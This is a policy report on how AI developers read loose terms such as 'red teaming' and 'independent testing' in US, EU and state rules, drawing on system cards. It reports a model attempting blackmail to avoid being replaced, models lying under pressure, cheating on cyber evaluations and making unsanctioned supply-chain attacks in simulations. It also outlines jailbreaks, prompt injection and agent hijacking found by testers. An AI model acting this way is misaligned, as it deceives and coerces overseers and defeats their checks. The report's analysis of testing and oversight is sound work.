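# How AI developers interpreted vague regulatory terms such as red teaming and systemic risk

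## The legal texts and the documents companies answer with

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023, governments have asked these companies to look for dangers in their models before release and to state in advance which risks they would refuse to run. Some governments now also want a report when something goes wrong. The pledges, executive orders and statutes that make these requests often use loose terms, such as "red teaming" (structured testing in which people or programs attack a model to find its flaws), "systemic risk" and "serious incident". These terms are sometimes undefined, and sometimes defined in a way that leaves most of the interpretation to the developer, at least at first. This gives developers interpretive latitude, a range of readings they can defend because the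 rule does not specify which one is meant.

Outsiders learn how developers interpret these terms mostly from system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. Companies published both before any law required them, which makes it harder to tell what the laws changed.

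### The texts and their present force

The first of these texts is a set of voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* (2023) described them as non-binding. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red teaming and a public report for each significant new release. They limited the model-specific promises to systems "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. These promises cover nearly every flagship model released since July 2023 if "current" refers to that date, but only models more powerful than any already released if it refers to the day of release. The companies intended the commitments to last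 until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not make clear whether a state law would count.

Three months later, President Biden made part of this compulsory. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued on 30 October, used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and red-team results to the federal government. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and later confirmed this in a letter to Congress printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive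 Orders and Actions* (2025). A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) that month, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the first. Developers no longer have to report under Order 14110, but California's law also uses the figure of 10^26 operations.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are also voluntary but reach further. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable" and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The text, reproduced as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)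 in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times, once to qualify risk assessment before and during training and once to qualify the use of evaluation results. Companies may also change their approach as the science moves, provided they explain the change in public. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published in March 2025, after the summit, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counts four further signatories and twelve published policies. By those numbers, at least eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline.

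The EU's AI Act is binding law. Since 2 August 2025, its Article 55 has applied to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models with protocols "reflecting the state of the art" and conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

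A Code of Practice spells out what these duties involve. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text and a statement by the drafting chairs. The chairs wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. The Code is voluntary, but companies covered by Article 55 must comply with that article whether or not they follow the Code. The Commission could not enforce Article 55 for the first year. From 2 August 2026 it could request information, seek access to models or have them recalled, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) set out in advance.

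California followed with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The act puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and report critical safety incidents. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

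According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation who counts as a covered developer. They also raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million. The loss of the audits matters most here because an auditor would have been the only outsider with a statutory reason to compare a company's interpretation of the law with its conduct.

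New York amended its RAISE Act in response to concerns that it was vague. When Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, copies much of California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts the $500 million threshold and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the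 first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

All three state laws face federal pressure. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. California's act, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

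### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, as well as a number of small firms for which the safety chapter matters little in practice, since it concerns only the most advanced models. An earlier copy of the page had 28 names. Eight small organisations have since dropped off the list and one has joined, but no leading developer has left.

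xAI signed the safety and security chapter alone. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For the terms at issue here the partial signature hardly matters, because nearly all of them sit in the chapter xAI accepted.

Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the refusal on 1 August 2025 in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, along with the US administration's complaint that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's main developers, are also missing from the list of signatories, though absence is weaker evidence than an announced refusal.

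Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, and Bertuzzi reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If Meta, which has not signed, places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it therefore works from the short text of Article 55, while signatories such as Anthropic and xAI work from a long chapter with a glossary. This gives Meta more room to argue about what a word requires, but less assurance that the Commission will agree.

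### The documents companies write in reply

The pledges mostly led to public documents. The statutes and the Code have added others that only officials see.

| Document | Texts that call for it | Who reads it | What the public does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul commitments, Code, SB 53, RAISE Act from 2027 | The public; the EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy | Redactions in California; under the Code, anything beyond a summary |
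| System card or transparency report | White House commitments, SB 53 | The public | Trade secrets, security details, most raw results |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Code | The AI Office | Everything beyond a summary |
| Summary of risks from internal use | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | All of it, unless the developer publishes it |
| Incident report | Code, SB 53 | The AI Office and national authorities; the Office of Emergency Services | Individual reports; California will publish anonymised totals from 2027 |

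The least demanding of these is California's transparency report. The full statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to state details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which may be not at all. A developer can comply by including all this in a system card. That is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with a long document that doesn't show which few paragraphs are legally required and which are voluntary.

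The EU's Model Report must contain far more. A signatory company must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results. The company must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it may submit the full version up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime. It can redact the AI Office's copy only on the basis of national security law. The company must publish only a summary, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and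 anything that would undermine its safeguards.

In California, a developer must publish its whole framework and may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. But developers submit their summaries of risk from internal use confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

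### Where the latitude comes from

Some texts use a word without defining it. The White House commitments never define red teaming. The Seoul commitments never define "severe", and they leave "intolerable" to thresholds that each company sets. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but it sets no number of users, hours or tasks at which use becomes extensive. A company can then adopt the word's ordinary meaning, its usual meaning among specialists, or a definition from another legal text. These can differ a good deal, and a company that picks the most convenient one has not obviously done anything wrong.

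Other terms have definitions, but the definitions themselves use vague words. The AI Act ties systemic risk to a "significant impact" on the EU market. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate", a word on which many of its measures depend, as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It defines "best practice" as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate that risk. If they all settled on shallow tests, those tests could arguably count as best practice. The Code guards against this by requiring "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations and defining the state of the art as going beyond best practice, but how far beyond is left to judgment.

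Companies have the most latitude where the law tells them to write a policy and then follow it. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, among them its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations and its use of outside assessors. The law sets no minimum for any of them. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, and its own framework must explain how it decides what counts. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026) describes the same approach in New York, where large developers must publish and follow their own frameworks. Developers have this freedom when they draft the framework. Once a developer has published a precise promise, breaking it can cost up to $1 million, so a developer that promises little has less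 risk of a penalty. A developer can also rewrite its promises, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

The regimes also differ in who can clarify vague terms later. In the EU, the AI Office can issue guidance, and the Code commits its signatories to interpret the Code in line with that guidance. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will have rulemaking authority. California gave no agency the power to define its act's terms by regulation. From 2027, its Department of Technology will recommend updates to three definitions each year, but those definitions concern who and what the act covers, and only the legislature can adopt the updates. Californians would have to wait for a court to interpret "catastrophic risk" or "extensively"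 in a case that the Attorney General chose to bring.

### A yardstick for judging the readings

Vague wording does not necessarily harm safety, because a company may do more than a vague rule demands, and a precise rule may keep a poor test in use for years. In the comparison that follows, a reading strengthened practice if it led to a test, safeguard, delay or disclosure that the narrowest defensible reading did not require, and weakened practice if it was used to justify omitting one that a plain reading required. Many readings had neither effect.

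Before federal guidance on red teaming existed, Order 14110 required companies to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons and a few other subjects. On the narrowest reading, a company that had run no such test had nothing to report. A company that ran a test in order to have results to submit would have strengthened practice. By contrast, a company that had signed the White House commitments might release a highly capable model without publishing a report, on the ground that a rival's model was slightly more powerful that week. If the commitments referred to the frontier as of July 2023, as their list of named models suggests, that company would have skipped a disclosure it had pledged to make.

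Two of the texts limit which readings are defensible. The Code directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and California's act calls for liberal construction "to effectuate its purposes". A reading that satisfies the letter of either text but defeats its purpose is hard to defend. The White House and Seoul pledges have no such clause, and no court or regulator to apply one.

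Companies can also break a commitment without interpreting its terms, as any Seoul signatory that simply let the deadline pass did. Delay may also be officially tolerated. In its FAQ, the Commission accepted that signatories to the Code might need time to implement it fully, and gave the cybersecurity measures as an example.

The hardest part of the yardstick to establish is that a law "led" to a change. SB 53's findings describe published safety frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had "already voluntarily established". If a company ran a test in 2024 and again in 2026 under a new legal heading, the law may have changed only the heading. The timing of a change and the company's stated reason for it are evidence that the law caused it, but not proof.

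What a developer did is harder to establish than what it disclosed, because the developer writes the system card and chooses what goes in. A test missing from the card may never have taken place, or the company may have run it and kept the results private, perhaps for good security reasons. A test that does appear may have been done badly, and the public does not receive the random samples that would help the AI Office notice carelessness. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest and reasonable overestimate of one's own testing is lawful. Comparing two cards reliably shows only what each company was willing to publish. Finding out what the companies did requires information from people with access, whether outside evaluators, regulators, or the risk-assessment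 staff whom SB 53 protects when they report a substantial danger or a violation.

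## Red teaming

Armies and computer-security firms used red teams to simulate attackers long before anyone tested a language model. The result of a network test is usually clear, because the team either reached the protected files or didn't. Results are rarely as clear with language models. A tester may get an alarming answer that would be useless to a real attacker, or fail for hours and succeed the next day. The pledges and laws that call for red teaming use the term without specifying how much testing is enough or which results should cause concern.

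### What the texts ask for

The White House commitments of July 2023 contain the longest list of subjects. The signatories promised "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of giving a system tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

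The White House text treats red teaming as one form of "model safety and capability evaluations", a field that it says still has open scientific questions. The companies were to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime, draw on independent experts, and publish the results of adversarial tests of whether a model was fit to deploy. They had to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as they could do so responsibly.

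A second group of companies signed a revised version that September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) kept the red-teaming promise but now applied it to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model so far. A company could no longer skip red teaming just because a rival's model was slightly more powerful. But the pledge did not require red teaming for a cheaper model that only matched the company's flagship, even if it reached far more people.

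Executive Order 14110 is the only one of these texts that defines red teaming. Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws may be discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviours or risks of misuse. The testing is "often" done in a controlled environment and "most often" by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, but the definition requires none of these, so a scripted questionnaire could qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* describes the definition as broader than the usual meaning in security, since it isn't limited to security and doesn't necessarily require an attack.

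The Seoul commitments of 2024 narrow red teaming to "severe and novel threats", which probably excludes everyday bias. In AGORA's copy, the phrase appears in the preamble, in a list of "current best practices" that the companies affirm. The eight numbered commitments that follow mention evaluations but not red teaming.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act uses the term "adversarial testing" and, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, never mentions red teaming. Some secondary pages suggest that it does. An AI Act browser hosted by INNOQ, for example, inserts "(red-teaming)" into the article under the heading "Legal Text". Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation a provider must keep, does mention red teaming, as an example of adversarial testing. It requires the provider to describe its measures for such testing only "where applicable".

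| Text | Term | What to look for | Who tests | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Internal and external red teaming | Misuse, societal and national security risks | The company and outside experts | Major public releases within scope |
| Executive Order 14110 | AI red-teaming | Flaws and vulnerabilities of any kind | Usually a dedicated team | Not stated |
| Seoul commitments | Internal and external red teaming | Severe and novel threats | The company and outsiders | Not stated |
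| AI Act | Adversarial testing | Systemic risks | Insiders, outsiders or both | "In particular" before the model first goes on the market |

The last entry in the table comes from recital 114 in the Act's explanatory preamble. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* prints the recital beside Article 55.

The choice of term affects what testing a company must do. A company might give its model a long written exam on laboratory technique to see whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. This exam was arguably red teaming under the executive order, because it was structured and looked for a risk of misuse. It would count as model evaluation under Article 55, but the company would still have to do some adversarial testing, since nobody in the exam played an adversary.

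### The missing details

Suppose two contractors spend an afternoon typing hostile requests into a finished chatbot, note that it refused most of them, and stop there. This fits the order's definition of red teaming. It is also, loosely, external red teaming, though a company would struggle to call it "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed". Under the AI Act it is adversarial testing, and the company's main difficulty would be the separate requirement that its protocols reflect the state of the art.

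None of the four texts sets a minimum testing time or number of testers. They also don't specify whether to test an early version of the model, the finished model without its filters, or the complete product. They don't specify whether testers can see the model's reasoning or only its answers, or which results should delay a release.

The timing of red teaming is almost as loosely defined. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has suggested testing at several points in a model's life. These include when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, whether in training or in use, when the developer adds web search, lets the model handle more text at once or lets customers retrain it, and when outsiders find better ways to draw out its abilities. A pledge tied to "major public releases" does not cover most of these points.

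The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supplies many of the missing details for companies that signed it. Test teams need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They must have adequate time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also test the safeguards under attack, and the more the company's case for release depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be.

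Red teaming is only one of the Code's example methods, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. But the Code does require "open-ended testing", meant to find unexpected behaviour. METR's sample framework for Code signatories, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), also includes open-ended testing. The company still decides what counts as failure, because the Code has each signatory define its own levels of risk.

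### Four activities with one name

Much of the confusion arises because companies use "red teaming" for at least four kinds of work.

Capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers may give the model hacking exercises or ask it to find the error in a laboratory procedure. In a human uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. Refusals can hide the model's abilities, so the best version to test is one that doesn't refuse.

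Testers attack a model's safeguards to see whether its refusals, filters and monitors hold. They may look for a jailbreak, a way to get the model to ignore its rules, or try prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. For these tests, the right version of the model is the one customers will use, with every filter switched on.

In an open-ended search, testers put the model in many situations and look for behaviour nobody predicted. The fourth activity, checking for harmful or biased output, is closer to quality control. It covers what the model tells ordinary users as well as hostile ones. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is about this activity.

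Even specialists differ on how to separate red teaming from other kinds of testing. The AI Security Institute has distinguished automated benchmarks, which put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick assessment, from red teaming, in which experts on a threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. Red teaming in this sense is largely capability evaluation done by people. The White House list also mixes capabilities, such as self-replication, with faults in output, such as discrimination.

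A company that reports "extensive red teaming" may have done only one of the four activities, and a good result in one is little evidence of a good result in the others. A model that produces no slurs may still be able to design an attack on a power grid. If testers don't try hard to draw out a dangerous ability, the model scores low on it, and if they don't try hard to get past a filter, the filter appears strong. Careless testing of most products has some chance of raising a false alarm, but in these two activities it mostly makes the model look safe, so a result means little without an account of how hard the testers tried.

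### What the system cards report

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reports more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers across all the company's red-teaming campaigns. That is far more than the narrowest reading of any of the texts would require, but the total combines very different kinds of work.

In one campaign, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement and had them seek help with planning violence. Each request went to both GPT-5's reasoning version and an older model, o3, and the testers did not know which model had written which answer. They judged GPT-5's answer safer about 65% of the time. This is decent evidence that GPT-5 was safer than o3, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5 gave a would-be attacker real help, because the safer of two answers can still be harmful.

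In another campaign, two outside groups spent two weeks testing safeguards with prompt injection attacks on the connectors that link ChatGPT to services such as email. They reported 47 findings. OpenAI alone decided which were notable, and it counted 10. It changed the safeguards before release and left some work for later. Of all the testing in the card, this comes closest to what a reader would want from a red-teaming report, because it gives the duration, the target, the number of problems found and a resulting change.

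In biology, capability evaluation came first and determined how much the safeguards mattered. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as highly capable and added safeguards, which testers then attacked. The law firm Burges Salmon describes repeated rounds of testing by the UK's AI Security Institute with deep, non-public access, including to versions of the model that don't refuse. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that the Institute had found one jailbreak that got past every layer, and that it was working on a fix. It released the model anyway, reasoning that anyone developing such an attack would set off many alarms and lose their account. That may well be right, but it means OpenAI did not count a complete break of the safeguards as a failure, and no law or pledge required it to.

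The card also covers the remaining work in some form, with automated checks for forbidden content and social bias, and tests for deception. The deception tests were mostly targeted, so the open-ended search was the least extensive of the four.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product released a month earlier that can act on websites for its user. Under certain conditions, the weaknesses let an attacker control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. The center's testers combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking of the agent and succeeded in about half of their attempts. According to Burges Salmon, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

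The strongest part of Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 is its open-ended search for harmful behaviour. Testers found that early versions would help plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt told them to. Anthropic traced part of the problem to training examples it had accidentally left out, and largely corrected the behaviour before release. In another test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned that an engineer was about to replace it, and had access to emails revealing that the engineer was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic published this result and released the model, noting that it had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

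The same card covers the other three activities. In an uplift study, people who used Opus 4 to draft a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for stronger protection and released the model under stricter safeguards than any earlier model. These included "constitutional classifiers", separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The British and American government institutes attacked several versions of these classifiers on Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, and found general jailbreaks as well as ways to disguise harmful requests. Burges Salmon reports that Anthropic changed the system's architecture and improved particular filters as a result.

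Some of Anthropic's capability tests also became more thorough. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic varied how much text the model could generate in cyber tests, and in some biological tests it counted the model as successful if any of five attempts succeeded, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Such choices can raise a score considerably, and a company that wanted a low score could omit them without breaking any American rule.

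Google, by contrast, mostly uses "red teaming" in its spring 2025 documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro to mean specialists and automated programs probing whether the model breaks Google's content policies, which is the fourth activity. It reports tests for dangerous capabilities separately, under its Frontier Safety Framework. In those tests, the model crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattack skills, meaning that a later version might reach the level at which Google promises stronger safeguards. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on mitigations, and it kept the model available. It published the first model card about three weeks after the public could use the model, so outsiders could not have used the card to question the release beforehand.

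Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 describes recurring red teaming with subject experts, tests of whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and checks on child safety. It doesn't give the hours spent, the number of testers or the success rates, and it reports no finding that changed the release. Because anyone can download Llama 4 and retrain it, a determined user can remove its refusals. Attacking its safeguards therefore reveals less than evaluating its capabilities, and Meta published its conclusions about capabilities without the scores others would need to check them.

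xAI published its card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after release. It consists largely of automated tests, with rates at which the model answered harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and scores on questions about biology and hacking. It gives no figures for human red teaming. One test measured whether the model lies under pressure, and Grok 4 did so 43% of the time. xAI's risk management framework, which carries the same date as the card, sets the acceptable limit at 50%. This is a rare case of a developer stating in numbers what would count as failure, and it shows that a precise standard can also be a very lenient one.

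Company policies lag behind the best of this practice. The Future of Life Institute compared how companies' frameworks in force in autumn 2025 provided for finding risks the companies had not yet thought of. Anthropic's framework specified no search for such risks before release, although the company ran red teaming and paid outsiders who reported flaws. OpenAI's mentioned similar programmes, aimed at vulnerabilities across its corporate, research and product systems. Google promised to keep assessing whether other areas of severe risk might arise. Meta described holding workshops with experts and running new tests if the workshops produced new scenarios. xAI had no dedicated process. Anthropic's published framework would therefore have allowed it to drop the kind of search that exposed the faults in early versions of Opus 4.

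Testing in 2026 made open-ended work look more important. In July the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes it harder to judge skill from a score. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with code that other people's programs rely on. The Institute publishes both studies, in which the model was the adversary, under the label "Red Team", along with its attacks on the monitors that companies use to watch their models.

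### The American reporting duty

For about fifteen months, Executive Order 14110 required US developers to report red-team results. The order tied this requirement to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write it. Until NIST issued the guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software exploits, or self-replication.

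The Commerce Department first sent a compulsory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security if it planned, within six months, to train a model above the order's computing threshold or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to complete a deficient answer and seven to respond to any follow-up.

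The proposal repeated the order's definition of red teaming almost word for word, so it did not narrow the term. It might still have reduced companies' latitude in practice, because the bureau would have written the questions. These had to cover red-team results but could go further. An official who received an answer with little detail could have asked how long the tests took or which version the company had used, and could have asked again three months later.

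The paperwork burden would have been light. The bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also acknowledged that the computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

Commerce took comments until 11 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order the following January. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which still allows the government to survey industry, so a later administration could revive the idea without a new law. Outsiders cannot judge whether the duty improved any company's testing, because the survey answers are confidential.

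A 2026 executive order took a voluntary approach. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, developers may give the government access to the most powerful models 30 days before release, and agencies are to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. As this report uses the terms, that process is a capability evaluation limited to cyber, and it would not by itself show whether a model's safeguards hold.

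### Is it for show?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed real exercises and the research literature. They found that red teaming varied in its purpose, what the testers examined, the setting and what happened afterwards. They concluded that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display of protection that protects little. Nothing in the White House or Seoul texts would stop a company from choosing the testers, the questions and the deadline, and then reporting the hours spent testing.

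Developers concede part of this criticism. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the lack of common practices makes it hard to compare the safety of different systems. OpenAI acknowledged in a paper on its external red teaming that year that a test's results can become outdated as the model changes. Developers respond that red teaming finds real faults, which they then repair. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent, the connectors and Anthropic's classifiers support this, since they would make little sense if the exercises were purely for display.

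There is also evidence that successive repairs strengthen safeguards. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* covered a report by the AI Security Institute on two years of testing. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, had risen from minutes to hours. But they could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

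That finding also explains why no text defines failure. If any successful attack meant failure, every model the Institute tested would have failed, and governments would have had to ban them all or ignore their own rule. A workable standard would probably use measures such as how many hours a skilled team needs to break the safeguards and how much useful help it then obtains. OpenAI's prompt-injection campaign supplied some of the necessary figures and Meta's card supplied none, yet both companies could truthfully claim to have red teamed their models.

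The criticism that red teaming is theatre therefore applies to some disclosures more than to the practice as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic did much more than the loose wording required, but the wording did little to bring that about. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the first White House pledge. The wording had more effect on companies that disclosed little, because they could describe their testing in a few general sentences and still claim to have kept their promise.

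## Independent and external testing

OpenAI alone decided which of the 47 findings from its prompt-injection campaign were notable, so readers of the GPT-5 system card have to trust the company's judgement of its own product. To reduce that reliance, pledges and laws call for testers who are "external", "independent" or "third-party". These terms overlap but aren't interchangeable, since a consultant who has worked for one developer for years is external to it but hardly independent.

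In its summary of a study of AI auditing, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes first-party audits by a company's own experts, second-party audits by outside contractors, and third-party audits by people with no relationship to the company. By that standard, a tester under contract to a developer is a second party, even if the developer calls it a third party in the system card.

### What the texts require

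In the 2023 White House commitments, AI developers promised both internal and external red teaming. Mondaq (2023) summarised the pledge as testing carried out "partly" by independent experts. The commitments do not define independence, so one paid adviser working for an afternoon could arguably have satisfied the pledge.

California's SB 53 leaves testing to the company and only requires large developers to state in their transparency reports the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. "Two outside organisations tested the model" would probably be enough, though it omits how long they had, which version they tested and what agreements they had to sign.

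The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates, and is free of the developer's control when it reaches conclusions. Financial dependence is the difficult part to judge, because the Code doesn't set a percentage of income above which an evaluator counts as dependent. A start-up that earns half its income from one developer probably is dependent, while one fee probably doesn't make an evaluator with many funders dependent.

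Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk, as well as testing the models themselves. The evaluators need expertise in both the risk and model testing, need sound information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. They should get the same kind of access and time as the internal teams. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activations and raw outputs, its system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. This rule protects the evaluators and also their tests, since a developer that kept the questions could train its next model to pass them.

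The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two situations, one of which is when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score essentially no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise and know of no change that would materially increase it. A flagship model that outperforms its predecessor will rarely qualify, so the exception mainly helps smaller and cheaper models.

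A model that outsiders have never tested can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, the company knows it well, and the company has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore release a series of small models without outside evaluation by comparing each with a 2024 model that no outsider had evaluated.

The other exception covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But the company sets the terms, and if every good evaluator declines because of a low fee, a short window and a strict confidentiality clause, it can still show that it searched. The AI Office would then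 have to decide whether the search was serious.

### Five parts of independence

A tester's independence is easier to judge in parts: who chooses and pays the tester, what access it gets, how long it has before release, whether it can publish, and whether a bad result can delay the release. Other industries have had trouble with most of these. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing AI audits, reports that some auditors of companies' environmental and social claims were compromised because the companies they audited had selected or paid them. Others struggled to get access, or found that the company could use a nondisclosure agreement to keep the auditors' findings secret.

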